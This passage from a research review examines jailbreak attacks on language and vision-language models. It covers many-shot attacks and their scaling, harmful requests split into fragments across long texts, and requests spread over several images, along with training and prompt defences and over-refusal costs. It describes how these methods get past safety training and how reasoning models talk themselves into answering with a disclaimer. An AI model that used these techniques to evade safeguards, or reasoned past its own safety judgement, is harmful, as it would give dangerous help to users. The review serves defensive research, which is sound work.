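| 256 | 60.7 | 36.8 | 13.5 |
| 1,024 | 77.9 | 60.7 | 24.3 |

Doubling C moves every value down one row, so the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. In general, reaching a level L takes n = (C/L)^(1/a) examples, and doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/a), which is 4 when a is 0.5 and 16 when a is 0.25. Raising K instead caps the probability. If K were 3, the probability could never exceed e^(−3), or about 5 percent, however long the prompt.

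Real answers are longer than one word, and every token adds to the total, so the measured values are often in the hundreds. The curve had the same shape in all three tasks and in tests unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to block without damaging a useful ability.

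### Delay or prevention

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while a model went through ordinary safety training. Harmful answers became less likely when there were few examples, so C rose, but the exponent hardly changed. They then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. C rose again, but neither the exponent nor K changed noticeably.

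If this holds in general, training only delays the attack. Context windows grew from about 4,000 to 10 million tokens, a factor of 2,500, in little more than a year. With an exponent of 0.5, training would have to make C 50 times as large to offset that growth. An attacker can also combine the examples with another kind of jailbreak, which in one of these experiments made harmful answers more likely at every length. The delay might still be enough for a developer that keeps its context window short, but its model would lack much of what customers want.

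Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. (Panickssery also co-authored the 2024 study.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks, mostly with eight to about 50 examples, that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's general abilities.

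They then tested the model on four sets of attacks. The downward slope disappeared on three of them and only became flatter on the fourth, which used harmful questions from the same source as the training data. The model's actual answers also improved. With 48 examples of insults, two judge models rated 3 to 4 percent of the original model's answers as appropriate, compared with 97 to 100 percent after training. On the fourth set, the share rose from about 55 to 98 percent.

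The training did little damage elsewhere. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a new task from examples just as well. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers more than twice as often as the trained model's, apparently because of a change in style.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data. Chat models use special markers to tell the user's words from the assistant's. A company can strip these markers from user input, so an attacker has to label the invented speakers some other way. Half the attacks in the training data used such made-up labels. The researchers say that without these labels, the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

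The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that their model would start to fail on the fourth set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They didn't check this because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but others have run Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000. A better comparison would be to train copies of one model on short and long attacks, with and without made-up labels, and test them all with several hundred examples.

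Meta had already added this kind of training to the Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on examples in which safe behaviour follows demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. It reports that this neutralised attacks of up to 256 examples with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Outsiders can't reproduce the internal tests, and the report doesn't break the results down by number of examples. We therefore can't tell whether the training changed the exponent or only raised C enough to cover 256 examples.

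In independent tests, Ackerman and Panickssery got inappropriate answers from Llama 3.1 8B in about 45 percent of cases on one set of harmful questions, before they trained the model further. Model size could explain part of the difference from Meta's results. Meta's published safety results focus on the version with 405 billion parameters, and Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe. The attacks also differed. In Meta's test, the final request was unrelated to the earlier ones, and Anil and colleagues had found that such attacks can fail when the examples are too similar to each other.

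These studies are compatible if the effect of training depends on how closely the training attacks match later ones in length, labels and subject. None of them shows a flat slope over hundreds of examples on a large model, which prevention would require.

### When more examples don't help

The power law implies that each added example makes a harmful answer more likely. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) designed a stronger version of the attack in *PANDAS* and ran the ordinary version on several small open models for comparison. The table shows how often the ordinary version succeeded on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

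| Examples | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | GLM-4 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 34.2 |
| 16 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 34.0 |
| 32 | 31.9 | 8.9 | 32.1 |
| 64 | 45.0 | 10.6 | 36.2 |
| 128 | 41.9 | 11.0 | 32.9 |

Only Qwen's rate rose at every step. GLM-4's rate leveled off after eight examples, and Llama's dipped after 64. The dip was 16 requests and could be due to chance, although a similar dip appeared on HarmBench. It is safer to say that the attack stopped improving than that it weakened.

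Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. Small models may be unable to use so much text, even if it fits in their context windows. Or safety training may have focused on attacks of a particular length, making the model safer at that length than at shorter ones. Qwen's answers support the first explanation. The share of its replies without a refusal fell from 46 percent at 32 examples to 35 percent at 128, and many of those replies were harmless text only loosely related to the request.

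A plateau in the success rate doesn't necessarily contradict the power law, because the law describes the probability of a given answer. Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power-law pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples. Beyond that point, the harmful answer might keep getting more likely while the answers the model writes barely change. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such probability measures are a limited guide to task performance. Forecasts of how many examples an attack needs should therefore be checked against answers the model writes.

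Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) question whether the examples matter at all. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, they tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of preceding text. They varied how many harmful examples filled the same length (128, 512 or 2,048) and found that the attack success rate depended mainly on the total length. The rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window.

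The content of the examples made little difference. Harmless questions and answers overrode refusal about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. A single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times also worked about as well, as did meaningless placeholder text. If the models had been learning to comply from harmful examples, none of these substitutes should have worked.

But nearly all of these prompts also opened with an instruction designed to get the model to drop its safeguards. When Kim and colleagues used a harmless instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted, though they complied more often near the maximum length. The results therefore mainly show how added text changes the effect of a malicious instruction, not that placeholder text alone would make a model answer harmful requests. They fit the finding from *LongSafety* that almost any long text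 made the Llama 3.1 models less safe.

Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse. In that version, harmful examples raised the success rate much more than harmless ones, as the original theory predicts. In the finished model, harmless examples raised it more. Meta's training against many-shot attacks may explain this reversal. A model that has often seen unsafe examples followed by a refusal could learn to refuse when such examples appear, but a long series of harmless examples would not trigger that refusal. If so, the training removed much of the effect of harmful examples but left the effect of length, which may even have grown.

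### What the examples may change inside the model

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, treat each example as a piece of evidence. They assume that a model has a safe and a harmful mode of answering, and that safety training has made the harmful mode unlikely but not impossible. If p is the initial probability of the harmful mode and each harmful example adds the same weight w, then after n examples

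log odds of the harmful mode = log(p / (1 − p)) + n w.

Suppose p, the initial probability of the harmful mode, is 1 percent, so the odds are 1 to 99, and each example of compliance with a harmful request doubles them. After seven examples the odds are 128 to 99, and the harmful mode has become more likely than the safe one. Safety training lowers p, which raises the number of examples needed but doesn't stop the odds from growing. Harmless examples lower the odds of the harmful mode.

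They tested this on seven vision-language models. For GPT-5.4, the attack success rate rose from 10.8 percent without examples to 29.2 percent with four, 35.7 percent with eight and 46.9 percent with twelve. When only two of eight examples were harmful, the rate was 12.2 percent, only slightly above the rate without examples. Examples from eight categories of harm worked better than the same number from one. This agrees with Anil and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics.

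The simplest version of the formula doesn't fit the numbers. If every example had the same weight, each group of four would multiply the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor. For GPT-5.4, the factors were about 3.4, 1.3 and 1.6. Equal weights would also eventually make the negative log-likelihood fall much faster than a power law. Zhang and colleagues allow for examples that partly repeat each other, and for a harmful mode that sometimes produces safe answers. Either could explain the mismatch, but a formula that flexible can fit almost any rising curve.

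Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. In both models, the activity after one example resembled the activity for other harmful requests. With each increase in the number of examples, it moved closer to the patterns for harmless requests, and after 16 it was clearly among them.

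One argument is that reading the examples has nearly the same effect as training the model on them, except that the change disappears when the conversation ends. The derivation holds only approximately, and only for small changes. It also averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it can't explain why 100 similar examples have a stronger effect than ten unless the size of each step also grows. That difference is the main thing the theory needs to explain. There is better evidence for the gradual shift in activity than for this explanation of it.

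### Newer models

More recent models resist ordinary many-shot attacks better than those of 2023 did, but some attacks still succeed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates of about 10 percent for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 examples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the rates rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7 and 12.1 percent with 256. Llama 3.1 8B was much more vulnerable, with a peak rate of 63.5 percent at 64 examples. The paper's figures for the small models are not entirely consistent. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gives 39.5 percent as the result for 32 examples in one place and as the end of a rise from 22 percent in another.

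Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates for GPT-5.4, and a rate of 50.5 percent for Gemini 3.5 with twelve examples. However, they altered the text of their examples to make the attack stronger, and larger alterations raised the success rate further. Their results show that examples can still greatly change a 2026 model's behavior, but they do not show that unaltered examples would. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) also describes an attack on GPT-5.4 that relies on the model's tendency to complete a pattern from a few examples.

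The link between size and vulnerability looks weaker in these newer results. Among four Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, the larger ones gave harmful answers less often at every number of examples. But twelve examples raised the largest model's rate by 39 percentage points and the smallest one's by 35, so the larger models started with lower rates, but the examples raised those rates at least as much.

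### Defences in the prompt

A company that runs a model can add its own text to every prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two such additions against attacks that used 205 examples about deception. Without them, the attacks succeeded 61 percent of the time. Putting examples of refusals at the start lowered the rate only to 54 percent, while putting a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text lowered it to 2 percent.

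Later results suggest that most of the protection came from the text at the end. Ma and colleagues used 50 requests to test Llama 3.1 8B with a safety reminder only at the start. The reminder reduced the attack's success rate from 48 to 42 percent with 64 examples and made no clear difference with 128. Chen, Zhang and colleagues put a single example of a refusal in different positions in a prompt for the same model. The attack's success rate was 63.5 percent without the refusal, 58 percent with it at the start, 42.5 percent with it in the middle and 4.2 percent with it after the final request. In that last position, the refusal still worked against attacks with 256 examples.

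Anil and colleagues didn't test how the warning affects ordinary use, and a model that reads a warning about jailbreaks with every message might refuse too many harmless requests. The single refusal example had little such effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which wrongly refused 9.2 percent of the harmless requests in one collection with the example and 9 percent without it. Its scores on long-text tasks also hardly changed. However, the requests in that collection are short. A harder test would be a prompt with 200 harmless examples about a sensitive subject, such as sorting reports of abuse for a charity.

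Average scores on ordinary tasks fell more when Zhang and colleagues added eight harmless examples to every prompt, by about two points for Qwen3-VL 8B and three for the 2B model. They therefore trained a detector to estimate the risk of each prompt. Low-risk prompts go through unchanged, high-risk ones may get an immediate refusal, and only uncertain ones receive the added examples. For Qwen3-VL 8B, this lowered scores on ordinary tasks by about half a point. Attacks with altered text still succeeded 24 percent of the time, down from 53 percent.

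All of these defences work only if whoever runs the model includes the added text. Someone who downloads an open model can leave it out, so for such models Ackerman and Panickssery recommend training instead, because it needs no cooperation from the user. They acknowledge that a determined user can also undo this training by retraining the model.

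## Do models refuse a harmful aim they must piece together from a long text?

A harmful request split into fragments is not stated in any single sentence, unlike one surrounded by filler or examples, which still appears in plain words somewhere in the input. Fu and colleagues tested 15 models on whole and divided versions of the same requests. The models gave safe answers to almost all the whole requests, but to only 42 percent of those whose fragments were scattered through 64,000 tokens of text, about the length of a short novel.

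### One explicit form and three divided ones

The test uses 100 requests from AdvBench, on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and fraud. Each request appears in four forms. The explicit form puts the original sentence into the text unchanged. The three divided forms replace it with fragments written by another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The single-hop form has two fragments that complete each other. One lists flour, baking soda, salt and buttermilk, and the other explains how to mix and bake them. The chain form has three fragments, each referring back to the one before: mix the dry ingredients, pour buttermilk into that mixture, and bake the resulting dough. The multi-hop form has four fragments, none of which names the baking soda. The model must infer it from two of them, one mentioning that the loaf must rise without yeast and the other that the dough contains an acidic liquid. The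 remaining two, on shaping the loaf and heating the oven, make a usable recipe only once the model has inferred the missing ingredient.

Every model received each form without filler, inside 16,000 tokens of an old book, and inside 64,000 tokens, which makes 12 versions of each request and 1,200 inputs per model. The fragments appeared at random places in the book, labelled as inserted facts, and the neutral question at the end referred to them. A model could therefore find them more easily than unmarked remarks in a real folder of documents.

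A different model checked all 300 divisions. No single fragment stated the whole request, and in 295 cases the fragments together implied it. Leaving out the other five changed two models' results by at most about two points. But 161 of the divisions (54 percent) included at least one fragment with a hint of harm. A model could refuse many of these by reacting to one suspicious passage, without inferring the overall aim. The models would probably have done worse if every fragment had looked innocent.

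The results depended little on which model split the requests into fragments. When Qwen3-Next 80B split the same requests, the results for GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, differed by an average of 3.4 points, and safety still fell as the text got longer.

The scoring is lenient, since only the judge's top score of 5 counts as unsafe. In one published example, GPT-oss-20b explained a software attack step by step and added a note about responsible use. The judge gave the answer a 4, so it counted as safe. The three judge models gave identical scores to 96 or 97 percent of a sample of answers, which suggests that the choice of judge has little effect on the results, but the cut-off is still lenient.

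### The cost of division and the cost of length

Without filler, the models answered practically all explicit requests safely. When requests were divided into pieces, still without filler, the share answered safely was 55.6 percent, about 44 points lower. In 64,000 tokens of text, the share for divided requests fell about 14 points further, to 41.9 percent. Most of this further drop had already occurred at 16,000 tokens, where the share was 43.2 percent.

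This calculation adds division first and length second, and reversing the order gives a different split. Placing the explicit requests in 64,000 tokens lowers the safe share by about 5 points, to 94.5 percent, and dividing them at that length lowers it by another 53. The total drop is 58 points either way, but division accounts for 44 to 53 of them and length for 5 to 14, depending on the order. The order matters because length lowers the safe share more for divided requests than for explicit ones.

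The sample of requests is large enough for the main result. Fu and colleagues resampled the 100 requests and estimate that the gap between explicit and divided requests is 40 to 48 points without filler and 49 to 56 points at 64,000 tokens. They caution that these ranges alone don't establish that the gap grows with length.

The averages describe few of the individual models well. In the table, the figures for divided requests are averages over the three divided forms.

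| Model | Explicit, 64,000 tokens (% safe) | Divided, no filler (% safe) | Divided, 64,000 tokens (% safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92 | 36 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| All 15 models | 95 | 56 | 42 |

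GPT-oss-120b's score fell only 9 points when the request was divided, but another 51 when the input was made longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell 92 points from division alone, so it could hardly fall further with length. Scores this low shrink the average drop from length, so the 14-point average understates the risk for models that handle short divided requests well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, was nearly as safe as GPT-5.2 without filler but 26 points worse at 64,000 tokens, a gap that a developer testing only short inputs would have mostly missed.

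Gemini 3 Flash also became much less safe on explicit requests, falling from 100 percent to 72 at 16,000 tokens and 55 at 64,000. It accounts for more than half of the average loss. The other 14 models average 97 percent at the greatest length, so most of these models nearly always respond safely to a plainly stated request in an unrelated book. This result is better than those in many of the tests with on-topic documents, which fits the evidence that relevant text weakens refusal more than length does.

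General ability doesn't predict safety on divided requests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score nearly the same in mathematics (1425, 1427 and 1433) on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. At 64,000 tokens, they respond safely 78, 52 and 26 percent of the time. The two best models in mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are the two least safe. Newer models aren't consistently safer. OpenAI's models improved from 16 percent for GPT-4.1 to 61 for GPT-5.1 and 78 for GPT-5.2, while Google's Flash models fell from 22 percent to 6. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so these results may not hold for today's leading models.

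Fu and colleagues repeated the test with all 520 AdvBench requests on three open models: GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The safe share for divided requests was 80.6 percent without filler, 57.1 percent at 16,000 tokens and 47.3 percent at 64,000. The share for explicit requests never fell below 97 percent. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the first 100 requests. For these three models, however, length lowered the safe share by 33 points and division by only 19, whereas division had the larger effect across all 15 models.

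The size of the loss also depends on the collection of requests. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b safely answered 69 percent of the 100 divided requests from HarmBench, compared with 40 percent of those from AdvBench. Both results show a clear loss, but neither gives a general failure rate for the model.

### Whether the models understood the fragments

To check that the safe answers didn't come from confusion, the researchers gave three models harmless tasks with the same structure. They describe the models' accuracy as high in a progress report on SoS-VO, a website for security research, and conclude that most failures happen after the model has combined the fragments, when it should judge the result.

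The check is too small to support that conclusion firmly. It covered only three models, which is too few to generalize to all 15. The paper doesn't state the number of tasks, but the accuracies come in steps of five percentage points, which suggests 20 per condition. With 20 tasks, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 84 percent. Accuracy also fell as low as 75 percent when the harmless task appeared in the text in one piece, which should be the easiest version. The model may therefore have given some of its safe responses to explicit harmful requests because it overlooked the request.

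However, overlooked requests can't explain the main gap. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave harmful answers to two of the 100 explicit requests and to about 60 of every 100 divided ones. Its accuracy on harmless tasks was 75 percent, so suppose it overlooked a quarter of the requests of each kind. Among those it understood, the safe share would be 97 percent (73 of 75) for explicit requests and 20 percent (15 of 75) for divided ones, and the gap would grow from 58 points to 77. For overlooked requests to account for the whole gap, the model would have had to miss about 97 of the 100 explicit requests, far more than its accuracy on harmless tasks suggests, while understanding all the divided ones.

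Confusion is a better explanation than caution for the models that seem to become safer as the text gets longer. Between no filler and 64,000 tokens, the share of safe answers to divided requests rose from 44 to 60 percent for Qwen3-Next 80B and from 8 to 22 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gains came in the multi-hop form, where the model has to supply the missing link: 35 points for Qwen and 27 for Gemini. In the chain form, where the fragments refer to each other openly, the gains were only one and three points. Greater caution would not obviously appear mainly where the fragments are hardest to combine, so the models probably failed to put some of the requests together. Counting open refusals separately from other safe answers would help to confirm this.

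### The fragments bring more than a hidden aim

Explicit and divided requests also differ in how much content they give the model. The original AdvBench sentence only asks for something harmful, and the model has to supply the content. The fragments can include details that the sentence lacks, such as the names of tools or materials, so the prompt may already contain much of the answer. The task then resembles summarising a document, which models refuse less often than a direct request.

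Part of the 44-point effect of division may come from these details rather than from the need to infer the aim. Giving a model the same fragments along with a plain statement of the aim would help separate these explanations. If the model then refused, the need to infer the aim would be the obstacle. If it still complied, the supplied details or the summarising task would be a more likely cause.

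The details also affect how much damage a harmful answer does. Someone who already has every fragment of a procedure gains less from seeing them in order than someone who starts with nothing. But the models sometimes did more than order the fragments. In one published example, GPT-oss-20b suggested several tools that none of the fragments mentioned.

Separating the fragments made at least one model less safe even though their content stayed the same, so the supplied details alone don't explain the failure. Fu and colleagues placed the same fragments side by side, within a quarter of the text, or throughout it, using texts of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. GPT-oss-120b was safe in 86 percent of cases on average with the fragments side by side, and in 68 percent with either of the other arrangements. Even in a text of 1,000 tokens, about two pages, spreading the fragments out lowered the safe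 share from 92 to 77 percent.

Bringing the fragments closer together without making them adjacent didn't help GPT-oss-120b, which is odd if distance is what matters. The model may treat adjacent fragments as one passage, which looks much like an explicit request when it contains a whole harmful procedure. Spacing hardly mattered for GPT-oss-20b, a model from the same developer. Its safe share was between 72 and 74 percent in all three arrangements.

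GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses was about the same whether the fragments were near the start, in either half of the middle, or near the end. Shah and colleagues had found that Llama 3.1 8B's safety changed steadily with the position of an explicit request. These results don't conflict, since the models and tasks differ, but advice about where to put a question may not help with fragments.

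In an earlier version of the paper, Fu and colleagues also replaced the old books with text on the same subject as the request. This made the answers safer by 11 points at 4,000 tokens and 32 points at 64,000. Most tests with explicit requests had the opposite result. The researchers suggest that relevant text makes the hidden aim easier to recognise, while an unrelated book obscures it.

A simpler explanation is possible, because they asked a language model for encyclopedic paragraphs that included legal and regulatory information. A long text that keeps mentioning laws against fraud could work like a safety reminder. The fragments may also blend into such a text, so that the tested model writes a general overview instead of the harmful procedure. A fairer comparison would use on-topic text that doesn't mention laws, and would count refusals.

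### More reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. GPT-oss-120b has low, medium and high settings for the amount of reasoning. Changing the setting doesn't change the model's parameters, so any difference in safety comes from the amount of reasoning. The table gives the safe share for divided requests.

| Reasoning effort | No filler (% safe) | 64,000 tokens (% safe) |
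|---|---|---|
| Low | 72 | 12 |
| Medium | 91 | 40 |
| High | 92 | 63 |

Without filler, medium reasoning effort is enough and high effort adds almost nothing. At 64,000 tokens, each step up in effort makes the model much safer, for a total gain of 51 points. This is strong evidence that the model can often recognise the harmful aim but doesn't do so by default. More reasoning doesn't fully offset the effect of length, though, since the model was still less safe with high effort in a long text than with low effort and no filler.

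Low reasoning effort reduced safety most when the fragments were hardest to combine. Averaged over text lengths, the share of safe responses was 31 percent for the single-hop form and 21 percent for the multi-hop form. At high effort, both were around 80 percent. The researchers suggest that a model with limited reasoning uses most of it to assemble the request, leaving little to consider whether it should answer. They also caution that difficulty alone may not explain the difference between the forms, which also vary in the number of fragments and in how openly the fragments refer to each other.

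The extra safety takes more computing time. Across all lengths, going from low to medium effort raised the safe share by 38 points and lengthened the average trace from roughly 50 to 220 tokens. High effort added another 16 points and lengthened the average trace to 599 tokens. These traces are short compared with an input of 64,000 tokens, but a company would pay for them on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless.

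To see what changes in the traces, Fu and colleagues sorted them using categories from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), which examines how reasoning models override their own safety judgement. In one category, Warning, a model notices the danger, decides that a disclaimer will take care of it, and answers anyway. Warning accounts for more than 55 percent of the overrides in every model tested in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. According to the team's report on SoS-VO, however, models that reason little often fail to recognise the harmful aim of a divided request at all, and with more reasoning they shift towards refusal.

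Published traces from GPT-oss-20b show both kinds of failure. At low effort, the model identified the inserted facts and planned a list of steps without considering whether to provide them. At medium effort, it considered the rules against helping with wrongdoing, but then treated the request as educational and wrote the answer that the judge scored as 4. At high effort, its reasoning reversed several times before it refused. More reasoning might fix the first failure by giving the model a chance to identify the aim. It is less certain to fix the second, because longer reasoning can also produce a justification for answering.

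The researchers selected these examples, and GPT-oss models' output is partly random, so another run could end differently. A trace is also an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. The comparison between effort settings is better evidence because it measures what the model did across many requests. However, it covers few models and gives little information about those that score low even though they reason at length by default.

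### Reminders and safety-tuned models

A reminder can prompt the same judgement with fewer resources. Fu and colleagues added an instruction to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, at three lengths.

| Model | Safe on divided requests, without and with reminder (%) | Over-refusal, without and with reminder (%) |
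|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68 → 97 | 4.7 → 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 76 | 3.3 → 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 → 99 | 2.3 → 13.3 |

Safety improved far more than over-refusal rose, so the models didn't simply start refusing everything. GPT-4.1 became much safer without refusing more harmless requests, although it still answered a third of the multi-hop requests harmfully at 64,000 tokens. The reminder removed nearly all of GPT-5.2's remaining failures, but the model then refused about one in eight harmless requests. That would be a serious drawback for a lawyer or doctor who works with sensitive documents every day. The reminder also describes the exact problem being tested, so a general instruction to behave safely, such as one a company might write without knowing about divided requests, could work less well.

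Training could make such a reminder unnecessary. When a prompt is harmful, *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a reasoning model to open its trace with a fixed eight-token sentence about thinking of safety first, and leaves the rest of the trace to the model. This reduced the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a collection of harmful requests, from 49.2 to 10.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. Training took about four minutes.

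In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) use 1,000 worked examples instead. They collected about 41,000 harmful instructions and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. They then kept a varied set of the examples that GPT-4o gave full marks for safety, relevance and logic. Training on this set raised the same small model's rate of safe answers across four safety tests from 45.4 to 93.3 percent.

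Both methods train on individual harmful prompts, so divided requests directly test whether such training carries over. SAFEPATH teaches the safety sentence only as an opening, but Jeung and colleagues found that a trained 8B model also repeated it mid-reasoning, more than eight times per prompt under one kind of attack. This gives some reason to expect the training to carry over, since a model that does this could detect a harmful aim as it emerges from the fragments. However, the sentence also appeared about once in every five mathematics problems, so harmless material can trigger it too.

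Fu and colleagues found that models trained with SAFEPATH and STAR-1 refused between 36 and 41 percent of harmless requests. If a model refuses that many harmless requests, a high safe share on divided requests would be weak evidence that it had recognised the aim. A model that refused 40 percent of all inputs at random, and answered the rest harmfully, would have a safe share of 40 percent on divided requests, almost the same as the average of the 15 models at 64,000 tokens.

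## Does safety with one image extend to several?

A harmful request can be split across pictures as well as sentences. In published tests, vision-language models give harmful answers much more often when the content spans several images than when it fits in one. This seems to depend little on the number of images and more on what they show, how the request is divided among them and what the accompanying text asks the model to do.

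### Nine relations between images

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, tested 19 models on MIR-SafetyBench, a collection of 2,676 cases with two to four images each. They started from 600 harmful questions about hate speech, harassment, violence, self-harm, illegal activities and privacy. For each case, a language model rewrote one question so that the text sounded neutral and the harmful aim lay in the relation between the images. An image generator then made the images, each with a keyword printed on it.

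The cases use nine relations, illustrated here with a harmless question about how to bake a cake. One case might show flour and eggs in one picture and a finished cake in the next, and ask what happened in between. Another might cut a picture of a cake into tiles for the model to reassemble. A third might ask small questions about several pictures and have the model combine its answers. In a fourth, the cake could be one of several dishes that all need the same kind of instructions, and in a fifth, the text could ask the model to use a bread-making method for the cake. The other four relations are a continuous series of pictures, two scenes in different places, a respectable setting around the request, and a result whose cause the model must work out.

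Only some of these relations split a request into fragments. A respectable setting, for example, adds context to a request that may be stated in full. The overall score therefore combines several ways of making a harmful aim harder to recognise.

A classifier labelled each answer harmful or safe. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, then sorted the safe answers into refusals, misunderstandings and evasions. Evasions are harmless but unhelpful replies, such as general science about the subject. The table gives the results for eight of the 19 models.

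| Model | Harmful answers (% of all) | Refusals (% of safe answers) | Misunderstandings (% of safe answers) | Evasions (% of safe answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.6 | 1 | 8 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 85.6 | 16 | 6 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.2 | 72 | 2 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6 | 65 | 3 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.5 | 4 | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 75 | 3 | 22 |
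| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Of the 19 models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the highest attack success rate and GPT-5.1 had the lowest. The two safest models date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues conclude that relations requiring more abstract, multi-step thinking are the most dangerous. This fits the open models best, since nine of the 13 gave harmful answers most often when they had to answer small questions and combine the results. But all four closed reasoning models were most vulnerable to a simple series of pictures showing an event in progress. GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers in 26.2 percent of those cases, compared with 10.4 percent of the cases built from small questions and 5 percent of the analogies. Its safety training may work better on requests that visibly break a task into parts than on requests to describe what is happening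 in some pictures.

### The same requests with one image

To measure the effect of using several images, Chen, Lu and colleagues tested 546 of the harmful questions both with one image and with several. For the one-image versions, they followed the method Liu and colleagues used for *MM-SafetyBench*. For the versions with several images, they picked one of each question's cases at random.

| Model | Harmful with one image (%) | Harmful with several images (%) | Transfer gap (points) |
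|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 65.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 36.6 | 81.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6 | 59.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 26.7 | 57.9 | 31.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.5 | 25.2 |

These gaps are probably overstated, because the researchers kept a case with several images only if it drew a harmful answer from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and passed their other checks. When a draft failed, the language model rewrote it, for up to five rounds. The versions with one image were not selected this way.

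A rough calculation shows how much discarding cases could matter. If the researchers tried all nine relations on all 600 questions, they made 5,400 combinations and kept about half. If GPT-4o would have answered every discarded combination safely, its rate of harmful answers with several images would be about 32 percent instead of 65, and the gap would shrink from 46 points to 13. That assumption is too favorable, since GPT-4o would surely have answered some of the discarded combinations harmfully. But the calculation also ignores the rounds of rewriting, which made the surviving cases stronger than ordinary first drafts. There is probably a real gap, but these data can't establish its size.

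The selection may also affect some models more than others. Qwen2.5-VL 32B comes from the same family as the smaller model used to screen the drafts, so cases that worked on the smaller model were especially likely to work on the larger one. The comparison covers only the most vulnerable model in each of five groups. It leaves out GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which might be nearly as safe with several images as with one.

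The result for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B suggests that the number of images is not the main cause. This model accepts only one image at a time, so the researchers joined each case's pictures side by side into one wide image. The model therefore received one image in both forms, yet its rate of harmful answers more than doubled. The increase must come from the content of the pictures, the wording of the request or the selection of cases.

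### Safe answers without a refusal

Of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's roughly 330 safe answers, only about four were refusals, and nearly all the rest were evasions. Chen, Lu and colleagues define an evasion as a harmless reply from a model that understood the harmful aim. But DeepSeek-R1 had to infer this understanding from the reply, and a vague answer can also come from a model that tried to help but lacked the knowledge. Such a model would become more dangerous as its knowledge improved, even if its willingness to help stayed the same.

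Misunderstandings affect the results most for the older models. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave harmful answers in 46.5 percent of cases, compared with 69.6 percent for GPT-4o, but it misunderstood about a quarter of all cases. Excluding the misunderstood cases raises LLaVA's rate to about 62 percent and barely changes GPT-4o's, so much of LLaVA's apparent safety advantage disappears.

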